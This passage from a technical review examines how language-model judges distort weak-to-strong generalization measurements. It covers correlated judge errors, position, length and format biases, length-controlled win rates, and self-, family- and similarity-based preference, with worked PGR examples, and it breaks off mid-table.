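The opposite problem is compression at the ceiling, in which the judge marks some of the strongest model's correct answers wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models on multiple-choice questions using another model's answers as the key. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models less accurate than itself and understate that of more accurate ones. It couldn't give credit for a correct answer to a question it had got wrong. The ceiling model is usually the most capable of the three, so this error can lower its score the most. A lower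 ceiling score raises PGR, as in the row of the table where t is 0.8 for the ceiling.

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge's errors can completely reverse the ranking of the models it grades. Suppose every question has two options, the judge answers 60% of the questions correctly, and both graded models get all of those right and some more. The judge agrees with a model on that 60% and on every question the model gets wrong, since the judge picks the same wrong option. A model with 65% accuracy therefore scores 60 + 35 = 95%, while a better one, with 70%, scores 60 + 30 = 90%. Each additional point of accuracy lowers the judged score by a point. Real models rarely fit this pattern exactly. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on a broad academic test, to grade ten leading models, the order changed considerably but didn't fully reverse.

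In these studies the judges' own answers served as the key, but a judge that reads a long answer may recognise good work that it couldn't have produced. Li's results on this are mixed. The three judges accepted correct patches from stronger coding agents more often, but on a set of web-browsing tasks, 12 of 15 automatic evaluators tended to recognise the successes of stronger agents less often. Compression may therefore occur at the ceiling in open-ended experiments, but the only way to find out is to measure t on the ceiling model's own answers.

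### Why win rates behave differently

Fiedler notes that the judged-score formula also applies to win rates, with "people prefer this answer" in place of "this answer is correct". If the judge reverses people's preferences at the same rates whichever answers it compares, its errors don't change the PGR calculated from win rates, just as equal errors don't change the PGR calculated from accuracies.

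But a judge's error rates are unlikely to be fixed, because close comparisons are harder than lopsided ones. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites work on ranking texts where disagreements were concentrated among pairs of similar quality. A judge will then make more mistakes about the model whose answers are closest in quality to the comparison answers, even if it treats all models alike.

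The Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two quality scores into a probability of preference, illustrates this. Suppose, for simplicity, that the weak supervisor's answers all have a quality of 0, the student's 1 and the ceiling's 2. The comparison answers also have a quality of 2. PGR calculated from these quality scores is 0.50.

| What the study measures | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
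|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Win rate, accurate judge | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 0.39 |
| Win rate, judge adds 2 points to all three models' answers | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 0.61 |
| Win rate, judge responds to only half of each quality difference | 26.9% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 0.47 |

The judge in the third row overrates all three models' answers by two points relative to the comparison answers, perhaps because of their formatting. If the study reported average quality scores, the extra points would cancel and PGR would still be 0.50. With win rates, PGR rises from 0.39 to 0.61. One point of quality changes the win rate more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Overrating all three models moves the student's improvement closer to 50% and the remaining gap to the ceiling closer to 100%, so the improvement makes up a larger share of the total gap.

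Even with the accurate judge, the PGR is 0.39 instead of 0.50, because it measures a share of the win-rate gap, not the quality gap. Replacing the comparison answers with ones of quality 0 would raise it to 0.61, even with the same accurate judge. PGRs based on win rates are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different comparison answers.

The Bradley–Terry model is a simplification because, as Vossler and colleagues point out, it assumes that preferences fit a single ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent quality scale.

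### More prompts and more judges

Part of the error in a judged score is random. A different sample of prompts would have given a somewhat different score, and the judge isn't perfectly consistent. When Li submitted the same patches to the judges a second time, their verdicts matched the first ones between 88% and 93% of the time.

This scatter averages out as the number of prompts grows. For a student with a judged score of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.3 points with 500 prompts and 1.4 points with 5,000. But if the score would have been 55% without the judge's excess leniency toward this student, more prompts won't remove the extra 5 points. They will only narrow the margin of error around the wrong score. Similarly, *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) says that more data can make rankings "more confidently wrong"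 if they ignore differences in reliability between judges.

Inconsistent verdicts can also shrink the measured gain, and adding prompts doesn't correct this. An otherwise perfect judge that reverses 10% of its verdicts at random has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so a true gain of 10 points shrinks to 8. The shrinkage cancels in PGR if the judge is equally inconsistent about all three models.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A panel of n judges with an average error correlation of r is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, or about 3.5 in this case. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons,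 one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored these shared errors.

A panel of judges reduces differential error when its members err in different directions. On customer-service conversations, some of Li's judges favoured one agent and some the other, and combining them brought the comparison much closer to the truth. On the coding tasks, the judges mostly erred in the same direction, and differential error was still detectable in 11 of 20 version comparisons after Li took a majority vote.

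### A small gap to the ceiling

The smaller the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling, the more an error in the student's score changes PGR. If the true scores in the worked example were 40%, 43% and 49%, the true PGR would still be one third. With equal errors (t = 0.9, f = 0.2), the judged scores are 48%, 50.1% and 54.3%, and PGR is again one third. If f rises to 0.3 for the student alone, its judged score becomes 55.8% and PGR becomes 1.24, so the student appears to beat the ceiling model even though its true score is 6 points lower. The same increase in f gave a PGR of 0.57 when the ceiling's true score was 70%.

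Random error grows in the same way. With 500 prompts and independent errors, the standard error of PGR is about 0.13 in the original example and 0.44 in this one. Using the same prompts for all three models usually reduces both standard errors, because difficult prompts tend to lower all three scores.

A poor judge makes the measured gap small even when the true gap is large. In the versions Li compared, t − f was typically between 0.19 and 0.38, depending on the judge. At those values, a true gap of 30 points would be measured as 6 to 11 points. Equal errors still cancel on average, but the random scatter doesn't shrink with the gap, so any single experiment gives a much less precise PGR.

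Low ceiling accuracy has the same effect. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, ceiling accuracy on school mathematics was only 7.4% in one setting and 12.6% in two others, so the gap could not exceed those figures. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) calculated PGR for several weak supervisors but found the variation in PGR between them uninformative, and used test accuracy instead.

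## Judges' sensitivity to order, length and format

A judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it reads the answers, and on their length and format. These biases distort a weak-to-strong result most when they favour one arm of the experiment over another. Order rarely favours one arm if researchers randomise it, but length and format often can, because a student learns both from its supervisor's demonstrations.

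### Order

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose the answer in a particular position, regardless of its content. Researchers detect it by showing the judge the same pair of answers in both orders and measuring how often the verdict changes, called the flip rate.

Suppose a judge picks the first answer on 10% of prompts regardless of quality. In a direct comparison that always puts the student first, a student no better than its supervisor would win 55% of the time. If the order is randomized, those verdicts favor each model equally often on average. Like other errors that affect all three models equally, they then shrink the gaps between the models but leave PGR unchanged.

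Some researchers show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts disagree. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested this method on five judges. It raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points on ordinary conversations. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because ties replaced some correct verdicts.

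### The June 2026 audit

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They measured the judges' agreement with the labels of three benchmarks, repeated many of the comparisons to see whether the verdicts were stable, and checked for effects of order and length. They switched off or limited the judges' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not hold for judges that reason before answering.

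On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with 79% to 85% of human preferences. Norman and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. Chance alone doesn't seem to explain this gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, but its kappa would be 0.77 if chance agreement were about a third, as the paper estimates. Ties probably account for much of the remaining gap, since the raw percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

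The results on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness, matter more for the weak-to-strong studies. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which several of those studies used as gold judges, agreed with only 66.7% and 67.6% of its labels, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 95.6%. On MT-Bench, the three models' rates of agreement with human judgements were within four points of each other. A judge's agreement with people about conversations is therefore poor evidence that it can recognise a correct answer to a difficult question.

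Two judges in commercial use, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly repeatable but strongly position-biased. Their test-retest scores were 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 means identical verdicts on every repeat. Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the first answer won. The bias was 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable and have the maximum bias of 0.5.

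Order also matters more on difficult comparisons. Swapping the order changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 38.0% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

Position bias can go unnoticed if researchers test for it with two identical answers. Soumik ran this test and found a bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge that is allowed to declare a tie can do so just because the answers are identical. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) report in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* that two judges declared a tie on every identical pair but were sensitive to order when one of the answers displayed citations.

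### Padding and markdown

Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Researchers can test for it directly by padding an answer without adding content and asking the judge to compare it with the original. They test for format bias by presenting the same content in two layouts.

Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between verdicts and differences in length on existing MT-Bench pairs, without padding any answers. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik used 50 pairs in which a model had expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. Other pairs presented the same content as plain prose and in markdown, with formatting such as headings and bullet points. In the last two columns of the table, a score of +1 means the judge always chose the longer or markdown version, and −1 means it never did.

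| Judge | Position bias (Norman and colleagues) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for padding (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

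The two studies differ widely on length bias in the first three judges. In natural pairs, answers differ in quality as well as length, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that the judge would ignore padding. Norman and colleagues caution that their result comes from one prompt and one way of measuring the bias.

Length bias also depends on the kind of padding. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, answers padded with empty filler lost 92% to 99.8% of comparisons with the originals. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini also penalised obvious filler, but chose the longer answer in every pair when the extra text sounded authoritative, even though the content was equal. These judges' length bias seems to be a preference for text that looks substantial.

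People also favor formatting, but less than most of these judges do. On 30 of Soumik's pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Citations can also sway judges. When Zhao and colleagues added source labels and repeated evidence to an answer without changing its substance, GPT-5.5 chose the new version 85.8% of the time.

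### How the length-controlled win rate works

Judges' strong length bias was well known by 2024. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4-1106-preview to answer AlpacaEval's prompts in its normal style, as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. They compared each set with the model's normal answers, using a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate was 22.9% for the concise answers, 64.3% for the detailed ones and, by definition, 50% for the normal ones.

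The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would have preferred a model's answers if they had been as long as the comparison answers. Dubois and colleagues first fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic(model term + c × length difference + prompt term)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses the same logistic function to turn score differences into probabilities. The model term measures the model's quality relative to the comparison model, the prompt term allows for some prompts being harder than others, and c is the strength of the length effect. The regression also compresses large length differences, so a huge difference has little more effect than a moderate one.

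They then set the length difference to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts. Suppose a model is as good as the comparison model, but its answers are one standard deviation shorter. Compression turns that difference into −0.76. If c is 1 and the prompt term is zero, the predicted win rate is 32%, and setting the length difference to zero raises it to 50%.

In the experiment with concise and detailed answers, length control narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, uses a similar regression to control its rankings for style.

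The concise answers still lost 8 points after the correction. Some of this loss may be deserved, because a shorter answer can leave out something useful. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues separate the win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information the answer contains.

The correction can also reward bad answers for being short. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, keeping only good answers about as long as the comparison answers. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Adding a penalty on large values of c reduced the figure to 12.2%.

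This penalty may cause the opposite problem for a student whose answers are all short. If the length difference hardly varies, the regression can't separate its effect from the model term. The penalty then favours attributing the length effect to the model, so the correction is likely to be too small.

### Why automatic correction can make results worse

Xu and colleagues studied a correction that gives every answer its own quality score:

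apparent quality = true quality + c × length

The judge's comparisons measure only apparent quality. Suppose length is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones. If the length coefficient c falls by one point and the true quality of every long answer rises by one, all the predicted verdicts stay the same. More comparisons don't separate true quality from the effect of length. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, changing c didn't affect how well the model fitted the data, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The "corrected" scores therefore depend on an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated.

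AlpacaEval's regression avoids this problem because it has one quality term for each model instead of one for each answer. But it still has to assume that a model's longer answers aren't better for reasons other than their length.

Correcting for length removes real differences in quality when quality and length are correlated. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the correction stopped helping once that correlation exceeded a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better, with a fitted length coefficient of 0.79. Correcting for length there reduced the share of the best summaries that the method identified from 0.52 to 0.43.

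Correction worked much better where length was misleading. On one adversarial part of LLMBar, it raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the correct labels from 58% to 86%. But Xu and colleagues fitted that correction using correct labels, which an open-ended study usually doesn't have.

Gold reward models have the same problem. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* describes a method that estimates length bias from the average score of answers of similar length and subtracts it. The method improved RewardBench results by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, which is good evidence that such corrections often help. But if longer answers really are better in a particular experiment, the method will also subtract some of the score they deserve.

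Researchers can measure the bias directly by having the judge compare two versions of the same content written at different lengths. True quality cancels in this comparison, leaving only the effects of length and order. Xu and colleagues showed that researchers can estimate c this way without assuming that quality and length are unrelated.

### When debiasing turns differences into ties

Researchers can also tell the judge to ignore presentation. Zhao and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on 100 pairs of answers that all reached the correct conclusion. One answer in each pair gave its full reasoning in plain text, while the other displayed citations but left out or weakened a necessary step. Two human annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the plain answer.

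| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Ignore citations, length and polish unless they add something necessary | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| Put correctness first and use completeness of reasoning only to break ties | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Declare a tie if the final answers are equally correct | 2% | 11% | 15% |

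Almost all the other verdicts were ties. The last instruction practically requires ties, so the third row is more informative. In that row, Claude and DeepSeek often declared a tie even though they were allowed to choose the answer with more complete reasoning. Accuracy stayed at 93% or above on pairs where one answer was plainly wrong, so testing only on such pairs would not have revealed the problem.

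Ties like these shrink a measured gain. Suppose the student's answer is better than its supervisor's on 60 prompts out of 100, worse on 20 and equally good on 20. If each tie counts as half a win, the student's win rate is 70%. If the judge then scores half of the wins and half of the losses as ties, the win rate falls to 60%, and the student's lead over 50% shrinks from 20 points to 10.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost differences by having the judge first convert each answer into a structured record without citations or formatting, then compare the records. The three judges chose the better answer 97% to 100% of the time, at more than five times the usual cost. However, the records list missing support, so creating them may already involve some of the judging.

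Another option is to train the judge to ignore presentation. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *FairJudge*, using pairs altered in order, length and format. The judge's agreement with human labels was only slightly higher with the training stage aimed at these biases (76.8%) than without it (75.7%).

### What happens to a student trained on short or clumsy answers

A student that learns from a weak supervisor's demonstrations may pick up the supervisor's style along with the task. If the demonstrations are short or awkward, the student's answers may be too, even when their content is sound. The ceiling model learns from better demonstrations, which are likely to be fuller and more polished. A judge that penalizes the weaker style will mark down the student and supervisor but not the ceiling model.

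Suppose the supervisor's answers earn 0 points for content, the student's earn 1 and the ceiling's earn 2. The table shows what happens if a judge takes off half a point for poor form.

| What the judge or correction does | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores content alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Marks down the supervisor and student | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 |
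| Marks down only the student | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Marks down only the supervisor, because the student has learned a better style | −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Judges fairly, but a length correction adds half a point to the supervisor and student | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.67 |

If a new training method teaches the student to write in a fuller style, PGR rises from 0.40 to 0.60 even though the content is no better. The last row shows the opposite risk. If the short answers deserved their lower scores because they left something out, correcting for length makes weak supervision look more successful than it was.

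The effect of response length on win rates could be large compared with the gains in published studies. Asking GPT-4-1106-preview to be concise lowered its raw win rate by 27 points, while training with ConG raised the Qwen student's average win rate by 17.5 points.

In the ConG experiments, fine-tuning the Qwen student on answers that the weak model wrote before preference training lowered its raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 13 points and its length-controlled rate by 14.5 points. Shorter answers therefore probably weren't the main cause. The student could have lost some of its ability or learned a clumsy style that the judge disliked, and it is hard to tell which.

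Researchers could test whether style lowers the student's score by rewriting its answers in the ceiling model's style, without changing their content, and having the judge score both versions. Any difference would show how much the original style had lowered the score. They would need to check that the rewriting hadn't corrected mistakes or added information. They would also need to use a rewriting model unrelated to the judge, since judges can favour related models.

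Whether to remove the effect of style depends on what the experiment is meant to measure. A user may reasonably prefer a clear, well-organised answer, so style belongs in a measure of how useful the student is. If the experiment is meant to measure how much of the strong model's knowledge and reasoning survived weak supervision, penalising clumsy writing makes the measurement less accurate.

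## Shared lineage between the judge and the models it grades

A judge may favour a model's answers because the two share a lineage, meaning that they share weights or a model family, or that one was trained on the other's answers or verdicts. Such links are common because researchers use the same few leading models to write training data and to grade results. If the judge favours the student but not the weak supervisor, a study can report a gain that the student hasn't made.

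Four different effects go under the general name of favouritism.

| Effect | What the judge favours | Example from a weak-to-strong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | Answers it wrote itself | GPT-4-1106-preview compares a student's answers with its own |
| Family preference | Answers from other models in its family | Qwen2.5-72B grades a student built on Qwen2 |
| Preference for functionally similar models | Answers from models that make the same mistakes, whoever built them | A capable judge grades a capable student from another company |
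| Preference leakage | Answers from a student whose training data came from a model related to the judge | GPT-4o grades a student trained on text that derives from GPT-4 |

Using a judge that wrote none of the answers rules out self-preference, and using one from another company rules out family preference, but the judge may still make the same mistakes as the models it grades. Preference leakage is the hardest to rule out because it depends on where the training data came from, which developers often don't publish.

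### Self-preference and answer quality

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, April 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. Each model chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, for example, judged the same pairs of their summaries without bias, the rates at which they chose their own should add up to 100%. The sum was higher for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair overrated its own summaries.

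Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4, without any special training, could pick out its own summary 73.5% of the time. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, and 500 examples brought both above 90%. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, though the researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests a simpler cause: a judge may rate text highly because it is familiar, meaning the judge would have been likely to write it.

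When a judge prefers its own answers, they may in fact be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated correct from incorrect self-preference using mathematics, factual and coding questions with known answers. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a mathematics problem and only one of the two solutions was correct, its own was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

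That 86% may overstate the judge's favouritism, because the judge had just failed the same problem and might have accepted anyone's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the extra votes for the judge's own answer counted as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

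The amount of this effect that remains after the control varies by model and task. In this replication, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answer on mathematics 54% of the time, and 20 percentage points of that remained after the control, though on only 20 problems. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, 23 of 44 points remained for Gemma 2 9B and 7 of 39 for Llama 3.1 8B. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

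For the open-ended prompts, the evidence that an answer is "inferior" is weaker. An answer counts as inferior if at least two of three other models preferred the competing answer. This method comes from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures self-preference as the difference between the scores a judge gives its own answers and the scores separate gold judges give them.

A judge's average self-preference can also hide a bias towards its own answers in some subjects and against them in others. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) cites a study in which Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured its own programming answers but marked down its own medical ones. On the paper's own mix of subjects, the same model's self-preference was close to zero.

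### Preference for the same family

In most weak-to-strong experiments the judge is not one of the graded models, so preference for its own model family is a likelier problem than preference for its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Checking only whether, say, a Qwen judge supports Qwen answers more than other families' answers would mix family preference with answer quality. The study used four families of openly available models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and no judge graded its own answers.

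Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three judges, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, also a lift of 7.6 points. The obvious method would have given Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, because Qwen's answers were generally strong and Yi's were weak. The lift was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7 across the four models. The lift didn't shrink when the researchers accounted for human ratings of the same answers.

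Familiarity seems to explain much of a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. On average, a judge gave each token in those answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers, and controlling for this reduced the preference by 61%. However, these were poor judges. They agreed with the human consensus on only 57% of comparisons, and swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict 55% of the time.

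Evidence from other judges is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to label personality traits in other models' answers, and found family preference only for some traits.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent family advantage when two newer judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, graded AI-written explanations of how parts of a neural network work. On description quality, the Gemini judge scored GPT-5.4 higher (0.58) than GPT-5.4 scored itself (0.48). On the paper's other measure, though, each judge scored its own family's model 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other judge did, about the size of the lift that Awuni and colleagues found. Both judges ranked the four tested models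 in the same order on that measure.

A lift of this size matters most when the student and ceiling models share the judge's family but the weak supervisor does not. In the worked example, the true scores are 40% for the supervisor, 50% for the student and 70% for the ceiling. A judge that adds 7 points to the student and the ceiling, but not to the supervisor, raises the measured gain from 10 points to 17 and PGR from 0.33 to 0.46. If all three models belong to the judge's family, the extra points mostly cancel in both measures.

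Zhu and colleagues used two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, to compare answers from Qwen models with answers from GPT-4. The Qwen judge gave the Qwen models win rates four or five points lower than GPT-4o-mini did. Each judge is related to one side of the comparison, so family preference alone would have produced the opposite result. Any such preference was therefore too small to outweigh the other differences between the two judges.

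### Measuring similarity by shared mistakes

Two models can be alike without sharing a developer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of functional similarity called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. Simple agreement is a poor measure because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions. CAPA corrects for this with a formula of the same form as Cohen's kappa:

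CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It applies to multiple-choice questions. To find the observed agreement, researchers multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, add the products for each question, and average over all questions. The chance agreement is

p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × average of 1 / (k − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The first part is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. CAPA is 0 for models that agree no more than independent models of their accuracy would, and it can't exceed 1.

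Suppose a judge has p = 0.8 and two students each have p = 0.6, on questions with four options. Chance agreement with the judge is 0.48 + 0.08/3, or about 0.51, for both students. If observed agreement is 0.70 for the first student and 0.55 for the second, their CAPA values are 0.39 and 0.09. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will score the first student at 70% and the second at 55%, although both are 60% accurate.

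To see whether real judges behave this way, Goel and colleagues used 8,707 difficult questions from MMLU-Pro, an academic test. Thirty-nine models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The researchers calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects ability, since accurate models both deserve higher scores and tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65, with the highest for the smaller judges. Similarity can therefore account for about 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy doesn't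 explain.

In one case the effect reversed a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Llama 3.1 70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

These results are correlational. Proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this. Every question also had a correct answer. A judge that shares a model's false belief about chemistry will accept the false answer, but it's less clear what a shared mistake would be in a page of advice, where similarity of style may matter more.

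### Why a judge from another company may not be independent

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with about 13%.

On the first leaderboard, having the same developer was associated with a rise of only 2.2 percentage points in how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the second, the rise was 6.6 points, and a shared architecture was associated with another 7.6. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers even when they had different developers and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a direct relationship between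 them.

The pattern also appears outside multiple choice. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared those ratings with ones they made themselves. The models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of roughly 0.65, and the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity was higher in the more capable groups. If newer models have continued this trend, switching to another company's judge will remove less of the shared error than it used to. The shared error that remains would also raise the scores of the ceiling model and the student more than the weak supervisor's, because they are closer to the judge in ability.

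### A similar supervisor teaches the student less

Similarity between the supervisor and the student affects the gain itself, not only how a judge measures it. Goel and colleagues trained three strong models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on labels from four weak ones (1 to 3 billion) across 15 language tasks with answer keys, for a total of 180 training runs.

Students gained more on tasks where they had differed more from their supervisors before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. It fell to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, so much of the raw correlation came from that gap.

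The likely reason is that a weak model has some knowledge that the strong one lacks. The student can therefore learn from its supervisor, although weak-to-strong training is usually described as bringing out the student's existing knowledge. Goel and colleagues separated these two effects by comparing the supervisor with the ceiling model. The student answered 71.9% of test questions correctly when the ceiling model was right and the supervisor was wrong, and 42.2% when the reverse was true.

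This suggests that the usual ceiling is too low. The table lists average accuracies, including a ceiling that counts a question as answerable if either the ceiling model or the supervisor got it right.

| Model | Accuracy | Gain over the untrained student |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% | |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | 4.1 points |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% | 7.4 points |
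| Usual ceiling | 86.3% | 11.2 points |
| Ceiling including what only the supervisor knows | 89.2% | 14.1 points |

With the usual ceiling, PGR is (7.4 − 4.1) / (11.2 − 4.1), or 0.46. With the higher ceiling, the same student's PGR is 3.3 / 10.0, or 0.33. The higher ceiling is generous, because no single model achieved it and some of the supervisor's correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

Taking the supervisor, student and judge from one family is convenient, but it can reduce the true gain while making the judge more lenient. Family is only a rough guide to similarity, though. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* swapped supervisors between families in an extra experiment. The Qwen student's average win rate fell from 52.7% to 51.7% with a Llama supervisor, and the Llama student's rose from 41.6% to 42.8% with a Qwen supervisor. The Qwen supervisor was stronger, which could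 explain both changes without any benefit from crossing families.

### Preference leakage

A student can inherit a judge's habits from training data the judge wrote. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Preference Leakage* (February 2025). They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned copies of the same student model on each set of answers. Two of the students then competed on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with the models that had written their training data as judges.

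The leakage score compares the two judges' verdicts on the same student:

leakage = (win rate from the related judge − average of both judges' win rates) / average of both judges' win rates

Li and colleagues average the leakage over the two students. If the related judge gives a student a win rate of 62% and the other judge gives it 38%, the average is 50% and the leakage is (62 − 50) / 50 = 24%. For evenly matched students, the score equals the difference between the two judges' win rates in percentage points.

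The experiments covered three kinds of relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data. In the results below, the student is a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and the judges are GPT and Gemini models. GPT and Gemini models also wrote the training data, except in the second and third rows, where the data came from Mistral models trained on GPT and Gemini answers.

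| Relationship between data writer and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
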